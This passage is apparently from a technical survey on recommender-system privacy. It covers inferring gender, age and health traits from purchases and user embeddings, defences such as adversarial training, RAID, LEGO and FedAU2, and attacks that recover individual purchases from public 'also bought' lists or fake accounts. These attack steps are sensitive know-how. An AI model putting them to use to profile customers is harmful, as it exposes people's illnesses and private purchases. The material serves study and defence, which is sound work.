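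4. Score the users set aside and compute the AUC.
5. Compare the result with guessing, and with a classifier trained on the same users' raw purchase lists.

A classifier's score on the raw purchase lists indicates how much information about a trait the embeddings could leak. If a classifier reaches an AUC of 0.90 on the lists but 0.60 on the embeddings, either the embeddings have lost most of that information or the classifier is too weak to find it. If both scores are close to 0.5, the purchases probably reveal little about the trait, so the test is not evidence that the embeddings protect anyone.

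### What Amazon purchases reveal

In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) tested what raw purchase lists, though not embeddings, reveal about the traits of 4,248 US customers who had shared their Amazon records and answered a survey about themselves. The data covered 1.8 million purchases, with a median of 291 per person.

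Most products had only a few buyers, so the researchers replaced the 910,474 products with 1,619 categories. They split some categories by gender when the product title mentioned men or women, and added genres for books. They represented each customer as a list of zeros and ones that recorded which categories the customer had bought from, but not how often. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then predicted one trait at a time.

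The survey asked about diabetes, smoking, marijuana and alcohol for the whole household and anyone sharing the account. A "yes" could therefore refer to someone other than the respondent. To reduce this problem, the researchers also scored the people who lived alone and did not share their account, without retraining the classifier:

| Trait | AUC, all customers | AUC, living alone with an unshared account |
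|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.893 | 0.962 |
| Female | 0.912 | 0.968 |
| Aged 18–34 | 0.808 | 0.813 |
| Aged 35–54 | 0.712 | 0.661 |
| Aged 55 or older | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| White | 0.791 | 0.763 |
| Black | 0.806 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.764 | 0.727 |
| Diabetes | 0.612 | 0.819 |
| Cigarettes | 0.728 | 0.766 |
| Marijuana | 0.634 | 0.589 |
| Alcohol | 0.631 | 0.683 |

The AUC of 0.819 for diabetes is much less certain than the other diabetes figure. Only 898 people lived alone with an unshared account, and 61 of them had diabetes. About a fifth of the 61 were in the test group, so the score depends on roughly 12 people with diabetes, and the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 0.97. Cleaner data also did not help with every household question, as the score for marijuana fell.

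The researchers call their results lower bounds, because Amazon has far more customers, full product titles and better models.

### Telling products

To find out which purchases gave people away, Berke and colleagues trained a second, simpler classifier that gives each category an odds ratio. A ratio of 7 means that buying from the category multiplies the odds of having the trait by 7, if all other purchases are the same. These are some of the highest:

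| Trait | Categories and odds ratios |
|---|---|
| Male | Men's nutritional supplements (6.1), condoms (4.3) |
| Aged 55 or older | Corrective glasses (5.1), blood oxygen monitors (4.8) |
| White | Pickles (5.6), trampolines (4.4) |
| Black | Hair extensions (9.1), exercise step platforms (7.7) |
| Asian | Toy musical instruments (6.6), rice cookers (4.6) |
| Diabetes | Shower caps (8.5), containers for used needles (7.5) |
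| Cigarettes | Ashtrays (18.2), cigarette cases (12.7) |
| Marijuana | Rolling paper (34.2) |

Needle containers make sense, since many people with diabetes inject insulin. A ratio of 7.5 would raise the chance that someone in a customer's household has diabetes from 12 percent, the survey average, to about 51 percent. Shower caps are harder to explain. With 1,619 categories and only about 3,400 people, some high ratios are probably due to chance.

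Deleting the obvious products would do more to hide smoking and marijuana use than gender, age or race. A few categories stand out for smoking and marijuana, but predictions of the other three traits combine many weak clues. A shop that removed condoms and hair extensions from its data would still have most of those clues.

Predicting gender takes very little data. The AUC for gender was above 0.6 with a random 1 percent of the categories, about 16, and above 0.8 with 15 percent. The AUC for diabetes was only 0.574 with half the categories, and it was still rising when there was no more data to add.

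Berke and colleagues also added product categories in an order that follows Amazon's growth, from books to shoes to Whole Foods groceries and then everything else. The AUC for predicting whether someone was 55 or older was 0.619 with books alone, 0.688 after adding shoes and Whole Foods products, and 0.868 with everything. A company that buys or merges with another can therefore learn traits that neither company's data revealed well.

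### When most flagged people don't have the trait

A classifier can have a good AUC and still be wrong about most of the people it flags if the trait is rare. In the survey, 516 of 4,236 respondents, or 12 percent, reported diabetes in their household. Suppose a test catches 70 percent of these cases and wrongly flags 25 percent of everyone else, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.80. Among 1,000 customers:

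| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 84 | 36 | 120 |
| No diabetes | 220 | 660 | 880 |
| Total | 304 | 696 | 1,000 |

The test is right about 84 of the 304 people it flags, or 28 percent. In general, for a trait with prevalence $\pi$, a test that catches a share $s$ of cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others is right about a flagged person with probability

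$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Only 7 percent of the people living alone had diabetes. Just 17 percent of those flagged by the same test would have the disease, although the test's AUC would not change.

The test can still do harm. An advertiser who contacts the 304 flagged people reaches 84 with diabetes, compared with about 36 among 304 random customers. An insurer could profit from charging the flagged group more, because 28 percent of them have diabetes, compared with 5 percent of the rest. The 220 people flagged by mistake would also pay the higher price, and might never find out why.

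Berke and colleagues warn that ad-targeting systems may infer traits from purchases even if the company using the data doesn't intend to predict them. This could skew who sees adverts for jobs and housing, where US law restricts selection by demographics. Berke and colleagues have no evidence that Amazon uses purchases to target its medical services.

### How much survives in user embeddings

Berke and colleagues measured what sets of purchases reveal, not what embeddings reveal. An embedding computed from someone's purchases with a fixed item table cannot contain more information about a trait than the purchases do. But the embedding could reveal more than these AUCs suggest, because it can reflect individual products, whereas the researchers had only product categories.

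Resheff, Elazar and colleagues (2018) described an early attack on the user vectors themselves in *Privacy and Fairness in Recommender Systems via Adversarial Training of User Representations*. They trained an ordinary recommender on MovieLens-1M, which has one million ratings by 6,040 people, without giving it anyone's gender or age. A classifier then predicted gender from the user vectors with 77.8 percent accuracy, compared with 71.7 percent for always guessing "male". Accuracy in predicting which of seven age groups a user belonged to was 44.9 percent, compared with 34.7 percent for always guessing the largest group. These vectors had 50 numbers each, but vectors of only 10 numbers leaked nearly as much, with accuracy of 77.0 percent for gender and 41.3 percent for age.

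Plain accuracy depends on how common a trait is, so later studies report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers in each group. A classifier that always guesses "male" then scores 50 percent, however many of the users are men.

Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, attacked three kinds of recommender before testing ways to protect them. Their attacker had the user embeddings and the traits of 80 percent of the users, and trained a small neural network to predict the traits of the rest. Without any protection, the results were:

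| Data | Trait | Guessing | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (films) | Gender | 50% | 70–75% |
| | Age, three groups | 33% | 57–62% |
| Last.fm-360K (music) | Gender | 50% | 71–73% |
| | Age, three groups | 33% | 54–58% |
| LFM-2B (music) | Gender | 50% | 62–68% |
| | Age, three groups | 33% | 33–34% |

In the last row, the attack did no better than guessing. The same attack worked on Last.fm-360K, so this failure is evidence about one dataset and one set of embeddings, and doesn't show that age can't be inferred from musical taste.

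In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) found similar leaks on MovieLens-1M, where they predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of 71 to 76 percent. One recommender they tested, MultVAE, uses a neural network to compress the unordered set of films a person has watched into 200 numbers, so its user vector is a kind of set embedding. They predicted gender with 72 percent accuracy from this vector and 76 percent from another recommender's vector of only 32 numbers, so a short vector is not necessarily safe. When predicting which of 21 occupations a user had, they reached 11 percent with the recommender LightGCN, about twice the 5 percent expected from guessing.

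Both groups also tried to predict an encrypted user feature from KuaiSAR, a dataset from a Chinese video app. Yu and colleagues scored 13 to 15 percent, hardly better than guessing among its eight categories. Feng and colleagues prepared the data differently, list seven categories, and scored 15 to 24 percent, so small choices in preparing a test can determine whether it finds a leak.

None of these attacks was tested on inferring illness, so a company whose embeddings are based on pharmacy or grocery purchases would have to run that test itself.

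### Comparing embeddings with raw ratings

*Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) provides the best point of comparison for predicting traits from raw lists of films. A logistic regression on people's full MovieLens rating histories reached an AUC of 0.865 for gender and 0.906 for distinguishing adults up to 35 from older ones.

If the classifier's scores for men and for women follow bell curves of the same width, the AUC of 0.865 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 78 percent. The embeddings in the 2025 studies gave 70 to 76 percent, so they seem to keep most of the information about gender. This comparison is rough because the studies prepared their data differently. A company can get a better one by running both classifiers on the same users.

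Bhagat and colleagues also showed that a recommender can infer traits from a short history by choosing which items users rate. Their system asked new users to rate films, supposedly to improve their recommendations, but picked each film to reveal as much as possible about the trait. With 20 ratings per person, it performed reasonably close to other classifiers that used the full history. The recommendations were hardly any worse, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

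### What the attacker needs

A simple classifier is often enough to predict a trait from a user's embedding. On MovieLens-1M, Feng and colleagues predicted gender with 74.9 percent balanced accuracy using a single-layer network, which just computes a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. Their best network, with two layers, reached 75.4 percent. A decision tree reached 63.8 percent, so a company that tested its embeddings only with a decision tree would have badly underestimated the leak.

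The attacker doesn't need to know the traits of many users. When the attacker knew the gender of a fifth of the users, about 1,200 people, the balanced accuracy for gender was 71 percent, compared with 76 percent for four fifths.

An attacker who can read a user's purchases but has no people with known traits on whom to train a classifier might ask a language model to guess the user's traits. *The LLM Wears Prada* (2025) found that language models infer gender from shopping histories with moderate precision, often by relying on stereotypes. All the models tested associated DVD players and vehicle lift kits with men, although women in the data had bought them more often. Such guesses are less reliable than a trained classifier's, but a company could still treat someone differently because of them.

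### Why traits appear without anyone training for them

A recommender learns whatever helps it predict people's choices, which often includes their traits. In the five-product example from the first section, the first number in each item embedding is high for prenatal vitamins and nappies and low for everything else, even though nobody labelled that number "parent". A customer who buys both has an average of 0.85 in that position, while one who buys running shoes and energy gels has 0.15. The recommender uses the difference to suggest baby products to the first customer, and anyone else can use it to guess that she is pregnant or has a baby.

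Resheff and colleagues tried to prove that such leaks are unavoidable. Let $v$ be a user's actual choice, $\hat{v}$ the recommender's prediction of it, $d$ the trait and $u$ the user's vector. $I$ measures how much information two things share, and $H(v \mid d)$ is the uncertainty about the choice that remains once the trait is known. They showed that

$$I(v;\hat{v}) > H(v \mid d) \ \Rightarrow\ I(\hat{v};d) > 0, \qquad I(u;d) \ge I(\hat{v};d)$$

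The first statement means that sufficiently good predictions must contain some information about the trait. The second holds because the item vectors are fixed after training, and the recommender then computes its predictions from the user's vector. The vector therefore contains at least as much information about the trait as the predictions do.

The theorem's condition is too demanding to support their conclusion that every meaningful recommender leaks every relevant trait. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and 80 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women would watch a certain film. Knowing someone's gender reduces the uncertainty about their choice from 1 bit to 0.72 bits. The theorem guarantees a leak only if the predictions provide more than 0.72 bits of information about the choice, which requires about 95 percent accuracy. For traits with less influence on people's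 choices, the recommender would have to be even more accurate. The evidence that ordinary recommenders leak traits comes from the experiments.

Recommendation lists can leak about as much about a user's traits as user vectors can. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* used lists from MovieLens-1M to predict gender and age, with an accuracy of up to 76.4 percent for gender and 46.5 percent for seven age groups, close to what Resheff and colleagues got from user vectors.

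Leaving gender and age out of the training data does not prevent these leaks, because the recommenders that Resheff and colleagues attacked were trained without them and still leaked them. A company has to remove the trait from the vectors, for example with adversarial training or attribute unlearning, which may make its recommendations less accurate.

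## Removing personal traits from user embeddings

A company that wants to hide a trait such as gender can change its users' data before training, change the training itself, or adjust the finished embeddings. In tests on film and music data, methods of the last two kinds often meant that an attacker could predict gender little better than by guessing, but they lowered recommendation quality by about 3 to 6 percent on average. These methods protect only the traits the company has chosen and labelled, and some attempts to remove a trait have made it leak more.

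### Changing the data before training

BlurMe (Weinsberg, Bhagat and colleagues, 2012) adds a fixed number of fake items to each user's profile, choosing items that make the user's real trait seem less likely. AttriGuard (Jia and Gong, 2018) picks a random value for the trait, then looks for the smallest change to the user's data that makes a classifier predict that value.

*Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2020) objects that both methods try to change the data as little as possible, which does not ensure good recommendations. Users also reveal the trait again whenever they accept a new recommendation.

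*Graph Embedding for Recommendation against Attribute Inference Attacks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested BlurMe on MovieLens-100K, which has 943 users. BlurMe almost halved the hit rate for the top five recommendations, to 0.184 from 0.348 for an ordinary recommender trained on the real ratings. It also protected users very little. The attacker's F1 score fell only slightly for gender, from 0.810 to 0.789, and rose for age, from 0.693 to 0.715.

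### Training against an adversary

During training, a company can add a second network, the adversary, that tries to predict the trait from the user embedding. The recommender then has two goals, to recommend well and to make the adversary fail:

$$\min_{\Theta}\ \max_{\omega}\ \ L_{\text{rec}}(\Theta) - \lambda \sum_{u} L_{\text{adv}}(u, \omega)$$

Here $\Theta$ is the recommender's parameters, including the user embeddings, and $\omega$ is the adversary's parameters. $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the recommendation error, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the adversary's error in predicting the trait. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much recommendation quality the company will give up for privacy. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives an ordinary recommender.

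Resheff and colleagues, who introduced this idea to recommenders, train both networks at once with a trick called gradient reversal. The gradient is the slope of an error, and training normally moves each number in the direction that reduces the error. A gradient reversal layer between the user embedding and the adversary passes the embedding forward unchanged, so the adversary learns as usual. On the way back, it flips the sign of the gradient. Each user embedding $u$ therefore changes by the rule

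$$u \leftarrow u - \alpha \left( \frac{\partial L_{\text{rec}}}{\partial u} - \lambda\, \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial u} \right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. To protect several traits, they subtract one such term for each.

Suppose the adversary computes a weighted sum $w \cdot u$ and turns it into a probability that the user is a woman. If it assigns a woman a probability of 0.8, the gradient of its error with respect to her embedding $u$ is $(0.8 - 1)w = -0.2w$. Ordinary training would move her embedding along $w$, making it easier to recognize her as a woman. The reversed gradient instead moves it towards the men's embeddings, and moves a correctly classified man's embedding towards the women's.

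With embeddings of ten numbers and $\lambda = 0.1$, this worked well on MovieLens-1M. Accuracy in predicting gender fell from 77.0 to 71.3 percent, slightly below the 71.7 percent for always guessing "male". Accuracy in predicting age fell from 41.3 to 34.3 percent, also about the level of guessing. The top-ten hit rate fell from 3.05 to 2.88 percent, a relative loss of 6 percent.

With 50 numbers per embedding and $\lambda = 1$, the same method made the leak worse, raising the attacker's accuracy from 77.8 to 86.0 percent for gender and from 44.9 to 70.3 percent for age. Resheff and colleagues suspect that the training steps were too large. Feng and colleagues saw a similar failure on Last.fm-360K, where adversarial training raised the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender from 71.6 to 98.2 percent.

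One possible explanation is overshoot, in which the women's embeddings move past the men's and the two groups are separated again with their sides swapped. The old adversary then guesses almost every user's gender wrong, but a newly trained one guesses almost all of them correctly. A company should therefore not judge the result by the score of the adversary it trained against.

### What a weak adversary misses

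An adversary can also fail because it is too simple. Take two women with the embeddings (2, 3) and (2, −3), and two men with (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The first number separates them perfectly. Suppose the company removes that direction by setting the first number to zero for everyone:

| User | Before | After | Second number squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First woman | (2, 3) | (0, 3) | 9 |
| Second woman | (2, −3) | (0, −3) | 9 |
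| First man | (−2, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Second man | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) | 1 |

A linear classifier can now only rank people by the second number, from high to low or from low to high. Either way, one woman ranks above both men and the other ranks below both, so the AUC is 0.5. A classifier that squares the second number gives both women 9 and both men 1, so its AUC is 1.

After the removal, the women's and men's embeddings have the same average, but the women's are more spread out. Training against a linear adversary would probably stop here, but an adversary with a hidden layer could learn the curved boundary between the two groups, so training could continue.

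### RAID: giving every group the same distribution

RAID, Feng and colleagues' method, tries to give the embeddings of men and women the same distribution rather than training an adversary. If the distributions match, no classifier can predict gender from the embeddings better than by guessing.

The method measures how far apart two groups are with the squared Wasserstein distance $W_2^2$, the smallest average squared distance by which the points of one group would have to move to match the other. It then looks for a central distribution $P^*$ that is close to all groups:

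$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\ \sum_{k} \pi_k\, W_2^2(P_k, P) - \tau H(P)$$

$P_k$ is the distribution of embeddings in group $k$, and $\pi_k$ is the weight of that group, which grows with its size. $H$ is the entropy, which is low when the points are tightly packed. Rewarding high entropy keeps the embeddings from collapsing into one spot, where they would also lose the information about people's tastes. The training loss combines recommendation with the distance from the centre:

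$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \eta \sum_{k} W_2^2(P_k, P^*)$$

In the example above, without the entropy term and with equal weights, the centre consists of (0, 2) and (0, −2). Moving each user's embedding to the nearer of these points also hides the trait from the curved classifier. If three quarters of the weight were on men, the centre would consist of (−1, 1.5) and (−1, −1.5), so the men's embeddings would move less. This weighting limits the total damage to recommendations but moves the smaller group's embeddings more.

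RAID first trains the recommender alone, since a centre computed from untrained embeddings would not be very informative. It then adds the second term. Recomputing the centre is slow, so RAID does it only at intervals.

Feng and colleagues tested it on MovieLens-1M, Last.fm-360K, LFM-2B and KuaiSAR with three recommenders: deep matrix factorization (DMF), neural collaborative filtering (NCF) and LightGCN. On LFM-2B, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender fell from 62–68 percent to 50 percent for all three recommenders. For age on MovieLens-1M, it fell from 57–62 percent to 33–38 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

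The clearest failure was LightGCN on Last.fm-360K, where the attacker's score fell only from 73.1 to 64.4 percent for gender and from 57.9 to 47.6 percent for age. The argument about identical distributions doesn't apply if training stops before the distributions match, so the embeddings still need to be tested for leakage.

Recommendation quality, measured by NDCG, fell by 6.0 percent on average. NDCG gives more credit the higher the right item appears in the list. Hiding gender reduced NDCG by about 15 percent on LFM-2B, 12 percent on MovieLens-1M and close to zero on Last.fm-360K. In a test with NCF, the top-ten hit rate was 0.106 without protection, 0.098 with the full method and 0.060 when the researchers left out the recommendation loss.

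### LEGO: several traits after training

Adjusting finished embeddings to hide a trait is called *attribute unlearning*. It saves the company from retraining the recommender, and the list of protected traits can change later. LEGO, by Yu and colleagues, first makes a separate copy of the user embeddings for each trait and removes that trait from it:

$$U_t = \arg\min_{U}\ I(U; A_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|U - U_0\| \le r$$

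$U_0$ is the original table of user embeddings, $A_t$ is the trait, and $I$ is the information that the embeddings and the trait share. The limit $r$ keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones, which protects the recommendations. LEGO then mixes the copies:

$$U^* = \sum_{t} \alpha_t U_t, \qquad \min_{\alpha}\ \sum_{t} I(U^*; A_t)$$

The weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and add up to 1. Only the weights change in this step, so it is fast. If the company later wants to protect another trait, it makes one more copy and computes new weights.

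Computing $I$ exactly is too hard, so LEGO trains a network $q$ to predict the trait and uses the estimate

$$\hat{I} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \log q(a_i \mid u_i) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \log q(a_j \mid u_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the trait of user $i$. The first term measures how well the network predicts each person's own trait, and the second how well the same predictions fit people picked at random. With equal numbers of men and women, a network that gives every user's real gender a probability of 0.8 produces an estimate of 0.69. If it can only give 0.5, the estimate is 0. LEGO thus depends on a predictor, as adversarial training does, and a weak predictor can make the estimate too low.

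The tests used MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and KuaiSAR, with the recommenders NCF, LightGCN and MultVAE. For gender, age and occupation together, the attacker's balanced accuracy, averaged over the three traits, was:

| Data | Before | After LEGO | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 42–43% | 28–32% | 29% |
| MovieLens-1M | 48–51% | 39–42% | 29% |

On the larger dataset, about half of the attacker's advantage over guessing remained. Mixing the copies may contribute to this, because the copy without gender still contains age and the copy without age still contains gender, so the mixture contains weaker versions of both.

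Yu and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the mixture can be than removing all the traits in one step, but this does not mean that either result is private. For NCF on MovieLens-1M, the estimated information about the traits was 0.504 for LEGO and 0.484 for the one-step version. Mixing was therefore only slightly worse here, but a lot of information remained in both. Across all tests, LEGO lowered NDCG by 3.4 percent on average. A looser limit $r$ would generally allow more removal but lower NDCG further.

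### FedAU2: traits in embeddings that stay on the device

RAID and LEGO both need many users' embeddings and traits in one place. That is impossible in federated training if each phone holds the data of a single person. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *FedAU2*, therefore use an adversary, which each phone trains on its owner's data. The server combines the phones' updates to the adversary and the recommender. For user $u$ with trait $y_u$, the phone minimizes

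$$L_{\text{rec}}^{(u)} + \lambda\, \text{CE}\big(h(\text{GRL}(u;\, \epsilon_u)),\ y_u\big)$$

where $h$ is the adversary, CE is its prediction error and GRL is the gradient reversal layer. The strength of the reversal, $\epsilon_u$, is a fixed number if the adversary predicts the user's trait correctly and zero if it doesn't. An adversary that has not yet learned to recognize the trait therefore leaves the embedding alone.

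The adversary creates a new leak, because its updates can tell the server the user's trait. For each possible value $i$ of the trait, the gradient of the adversary's last layer is

$$(\hat{y}_i - y_i)\, z$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted probability, $y_i$ is 1 for the true value and 0 for the others, and $z$ is the input to the layer. If the adversary gives a woman a probability of 0.7 of being a woman, the factor is −0.3 for "woman" and +0.3 for "man". Only the true value has a negative factor, which makes it easy to identify.

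FedAU2 hides this pattern by multiplying part of the signal inside the adversary by random numbers centred on 1 and adding random noise. In one test on MovieLens-1M, the server could infer gender from the updates with 90 percent accuracy without this protection and 58 percent with it. Stronger randomness hides the pattern better but weakens the adversary, which then removes less of the trait from the embeddings.

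Li and colleagues tested the method on MovieLens-100K, MovieLens-1M and Last.fm-360K with three federated recommenders. It lowered NDCG by 4.5 percent on average. The results for gender on MovieLens-1M can be set beside those of RAID and LEGO:

| Method | Recommender | Attacker before | Attacker after | Change in NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAID | DMF | 74.9% | 50.0% | −12% |
| | NCF | 74.9% | 50.0% | −13% |
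| | LightGCN | 70.2% | 50.0% | −12% |
| LEGO, gender only | NCF | 76.1% | 47.5% | −3% |
| | LightGCN | 71.3% | 51.2% | −2% |
| | MultVAE | 72.1% | 53.2% | 0% |
| FedAU2 | FedNCF | 70.3% | 51.4% | −10% |
| | FedVAE | 72.0% | 55.4% | −4% |
| | FedRAP | 70.9% | 62.8% | +2% |

The attacker columns show balanced accuracy. In the table, LEGO appears to hide a single trait with less loss of recommendation quality than RAID, but the studies prepared their data differently. FedAU2 also faced a weaker attacker, who knew the traits of 20 percent of the users instead of 80 percent. FedRAP stores a large table of numbers for each user. To save time, the researchers showed the adversary only a condensed version, while the attacker could use the whole table, which may explain FedAU2's poor result with FedRAP.

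### GERAI and noise that targets no trait

GERAI, by Zhang and colleagues, combines differential privacy with a graph recommender, which computes each user's embedding from the user's details and the items linked to that user. These details include gender, age and occupation because they improve recommendations. GERAI adds noise in two places.

First, it perturbs the details before the recommender receives them, with a local differential privacy budget of $\varepsilon = 20$. That allows a probability ratio of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, for a person's details as a whole. The method splits the budget evenly among eight randomly chosen details and deletes the rest, so each of the eight has $\varepsilon = 2.5$. If gender is among them, a report that marks only "man" is still about 12 times as likely to come from a man as from a woman.

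Second, it adds noise to the training loss. For a score difference $x$ between an item that the user has rated and one that the user hasn't, GERAI replaces the usual ranking loss with the approximation

$$\log 2 - \frac{x}{2} + \frac{x^2}{8}$$

and adds random noise to the coefficients of this polynomial, with $\varepsilon = 0.4$. That guarantee covers one training example, meaning one user with one rated and one unrated item. It does not cover a trait, which an attacker infers from a person's whole history. The proof also treats the noisy loss as fixed, although its coefficients change as the network learns, so the total epsilon for a full training run may be higher.

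On MovieLens-100K, GERAI reduced the attacker's F1 score for gender from 0.851 to 0.760, compared with a similar recommender without noise. The score fell only from 0.697 to 0.677 for age and from 0.277 to 0.260 for occupation. The top-five hit rate of the recommendations fell from 0.365 to 0.333. The attacker saw the films each user had rated and the top five recommendations, but not the embeddings, so the test provides no evidence about the embeddings themselves. No recommender can change what a user has already rated, which limits how far any method could lower the attacker's score in this test.

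Later studies have criticized untargeted noise. Li and colleagues argue that it cannot single out the trait a user wants to hide and often makes recommendations much worse. Feng and colleagues found that noise cut NCF's top-ten hit rate on MovieLens-1M from 0.106 to 0.015, but lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy in predicting gender only from 74.9 to 73.4 percent. This is probably because ranking thousands of films depends on small differences between embeddings, while gender is a broad pattern that remains after noise is added. Yu and colleagues found that noise lowered NDCG by 48 percent on average and hid traits less well than LEGO.

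These studies did not test GERAI itself. Noise also has an advantage over targeted removal because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, it does not depend on guessing which classifier the attacker will use.

### When another classifier finds the trait

Their main example of that problem is RAP, the method of Beigi and colleagues, which trains a recommender against one particular adversary. RAP gave no protection against two classifiers that Zhang and colleagues used to infer gender. A decision tree had an F1 score of 0.670 on RAP and 0.651 on an ordinary recommender, and a nearest-neighbour classifier had 0.619 on RAP and 0.561 on the ordinary recommender.

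Resheff and colleagues acknowledge that other classifiers may still recover a trait after adversarial training, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) found with text embeddings. They tried seven more classifiers on their own ten-number embeddings, and none predicted gender with more than 71.8 percent accuracy. That is reassuring, but accuracy can miss a leak when most users are men. Suppose a classifier gives some users a 45 percent chance of being a woman and the rest a 20 percent chance. It guesses "male" for everyone, so its accuracy is no better than the baseline, but its AUC would reveal that it has found a group in which women are more than twice as common.

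Feng and colleagues tested RAID against eight other types of classifier on MovieLens-1M. Balanced accuracy for gender ranged from 41.0 percent, for a support vector machine, to 53.5 percent. The 41.0 percent score doesn't indicate strong protection, because an attacker who reversed all of the support vector machine's answers would reach a balanced accuracy of 59.0 percent.

The scores are probably this low because RAID balances men and women over all users together. If the women whose gender the attacker knows have slightly higher values than the known men, the remaining women must have slightly lower values than the remaining men. A classifier trained on the first group then tends to misclassify the second. An attacker could notice this by testing the classifier on some of the known users, so an audit should treat scores well below guessing as a leak.

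### Unlisted traits, labels and new purchases

Removing one trait does little to hide another. When Yu and colleagues removed occupation from LightGCN's embeddings on MovieLens-1M, balanced accuracy for gender fell only from 71.3 to 70.7 percent. Resheff and colleagues argue that a company cannot remove every trait related to people's choices, because nothing would remain to base recommendations on. They intend their method for a short list of protected traits, which is reasonable, but it means a company cannot call the resulting embeddings anonymous.

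The company also needs to know which users have the traits it wants to remove. To hide pregnancy or illness, it would have to collect a list of pregnant or ill customers, and that list may be more sensitive than the embeddings. FedAU2 reduces this problem by keeping the trait labels on users' phones, though each phone still needs its owner's label. RAID and LEGO handle only traits with separate categories, so a company would have to divide income, for example, into bands.

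LEGO changes the user embeddings but not the item table. If the company uses the original item table to recompute a customer's embedding after a new purchase, the new embedding can reveal the trait again. Embeddings for new customers can also reveal their traits, which the company may not know. The company would have to repeat the removal in both cases. Anyone with both the item table and a customer's purchase history could also compute an unprotected embedding.

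### Traits in the recommendations

Recommendation lists can also reveal a trait. A list computed only from a fixed item table and a user embedding with no information about gender could not reveal gender. In practice, removal is often incomplete, and many services leave out items the user has already bought, so the list also depends on the purchase history.

Beigi and colleagues designed RAP to address this problem. Its adversary tries to infer the trait from the user's embedding, the items the user has rated and the items the system is about to recommend. The recommender learns to choose items that are relevant but make the trait hard to infer from the combined list. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, RAP lowered a neural network's F1 score for gender from 0.810 to 0.787 and the recommender's top-five hit rate from 0.348 to 0.319, compared with an ordinary recommender. The tests of RAID,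 LEGO and FedAU2 measured leaks from embeddings or training updates, so a company that uses one of these methods would have to test its recommendation lists for leaks separately.

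## Inferring a person's purchases from a recommender's outputs

A recommender's outputs can reveal individual purchases as well as traits. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need the customer's own recommendations, because the related-product lists a shop shows everyone change when somebody buys something. Few of the known attacks use the shop's own embeddings, so keeping the item embedding table secret does little to stop them.

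### Changes in "also bought" lists

Many shops list what "customers who bought this item also bought". *You Might Also Like* (Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, 2011) showed how to infer one customer's purchases from changes in these public lists. The attacker needs to know some of the customer's earlier purchases, perhaps from public reviews, and saves the lists for those items every day. If the same product enters or climbs several of the lists at once, the customer has probably just bought it.

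Suppose a customer has reviewed a beekeeping manual, a Welsh dictionary and a guide to repairing accordions. A book about bankruptcy later appears in the recommendation lists for all three. Very few people own that combination of books, so the reviewer is the most likely buyer.

Obscure items give the attacker the clearest signal. A popular measure of how closely two products are related is

$$\frac{N_{ij}}{\sqrt{N_i N_j}}$$

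where $N_{ij}$ counts the customers who bought both products, and $N_i$ and $N_j$ count those who bought each. If the manual has 16 buyers and the bankruptcy book now has 26, their first shared buyer raises the score from 0 to 0.049. If the customer had reviewed a bestseller with 10,000 buyers instead, the same purchase would raise the score to only 0.002, and the bestseller's list would probably stay the same.

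Calandrino and colleagues tested the attack on several websites. On LibraryThing, where people catalogue their books, they followed three very active users for four months and assumed the attacker knew 200 books from each collection. The attack made 58 inferences per user with a loose threshold, half of them correct, and six with a strict threshold, 90 percent of them correct. It performed worse on the music site Last.fm, which updated its lists only once during the experiment, so millions of other listeners had contributed to each change.

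Hunch, another recommendation site, asked its users personal questions and published statistics on which answers went together. The attack correctly inferred 74 percent of the hidden answers of eight simulated users. A predictor that used the same statistics, but not their changes over time, got 34 percent right. The changes therefore revealed more about a particular user's answers than could be predicted from what similar people tend to answer.

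On Amazon, the researchers could check an inference only if the customer later reviewed the product. In one case, a gay-themed film entered the lists for five items that a customer had reviewed. Its sales rank improved from just under 50,000 to under 20,000 at about the same time, and the customer reviewed the film within a month. This customer chose to make the purchase public, but the attack works the same way on people who don't.

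For a larger test, the researchers built a similar recommender from the ratings of 10,000 Netflix users. The attacker knew half of each target's history, at least 100 films, and recovered 4.5 percent of the targets' new ratings in one month with 90 percent accuracy. They kept the number of users small because, with all 460,000, too many people would have rated the same films on the same day. Customers of large shops are generally safer for the same reason.

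Calandrino and colleagues also describe an attack that uses fake accounts against recommenders that suggest items bought by the $k$ customers most similar to the user. The attacker creates $k$ accounts and gives each of them about eight items that the target has bought. The $k$ customers most similar to any one fake account are then the other $k-1$ fakes and the target, so any new item recommended to that account must come from the target's history.

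Neither attack uses embeddings. A shop can make the first attack harder by shortening its lists, since the lowest positions change most easily, and by updating the lists of rarely bought items only a few times a year. It can also limit automated downloads. None of these measures fully prevents the attack.

### Membership inference with a substitute recommender

Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, tested whether an attacker could find out if a company had used someone's data to train its recommender. The answer is sensitive if, for example, everyone in the training data has the same illness. Their attacker sees the person's past items and current recommendations, but no scores, and proceeds as follows:

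1. Collect other people's ratings and divide these people into members and non-members.
2. Train a substitute recommender on the members' ratings. Members get personal recommendations from it, and non-members get the most popular items.
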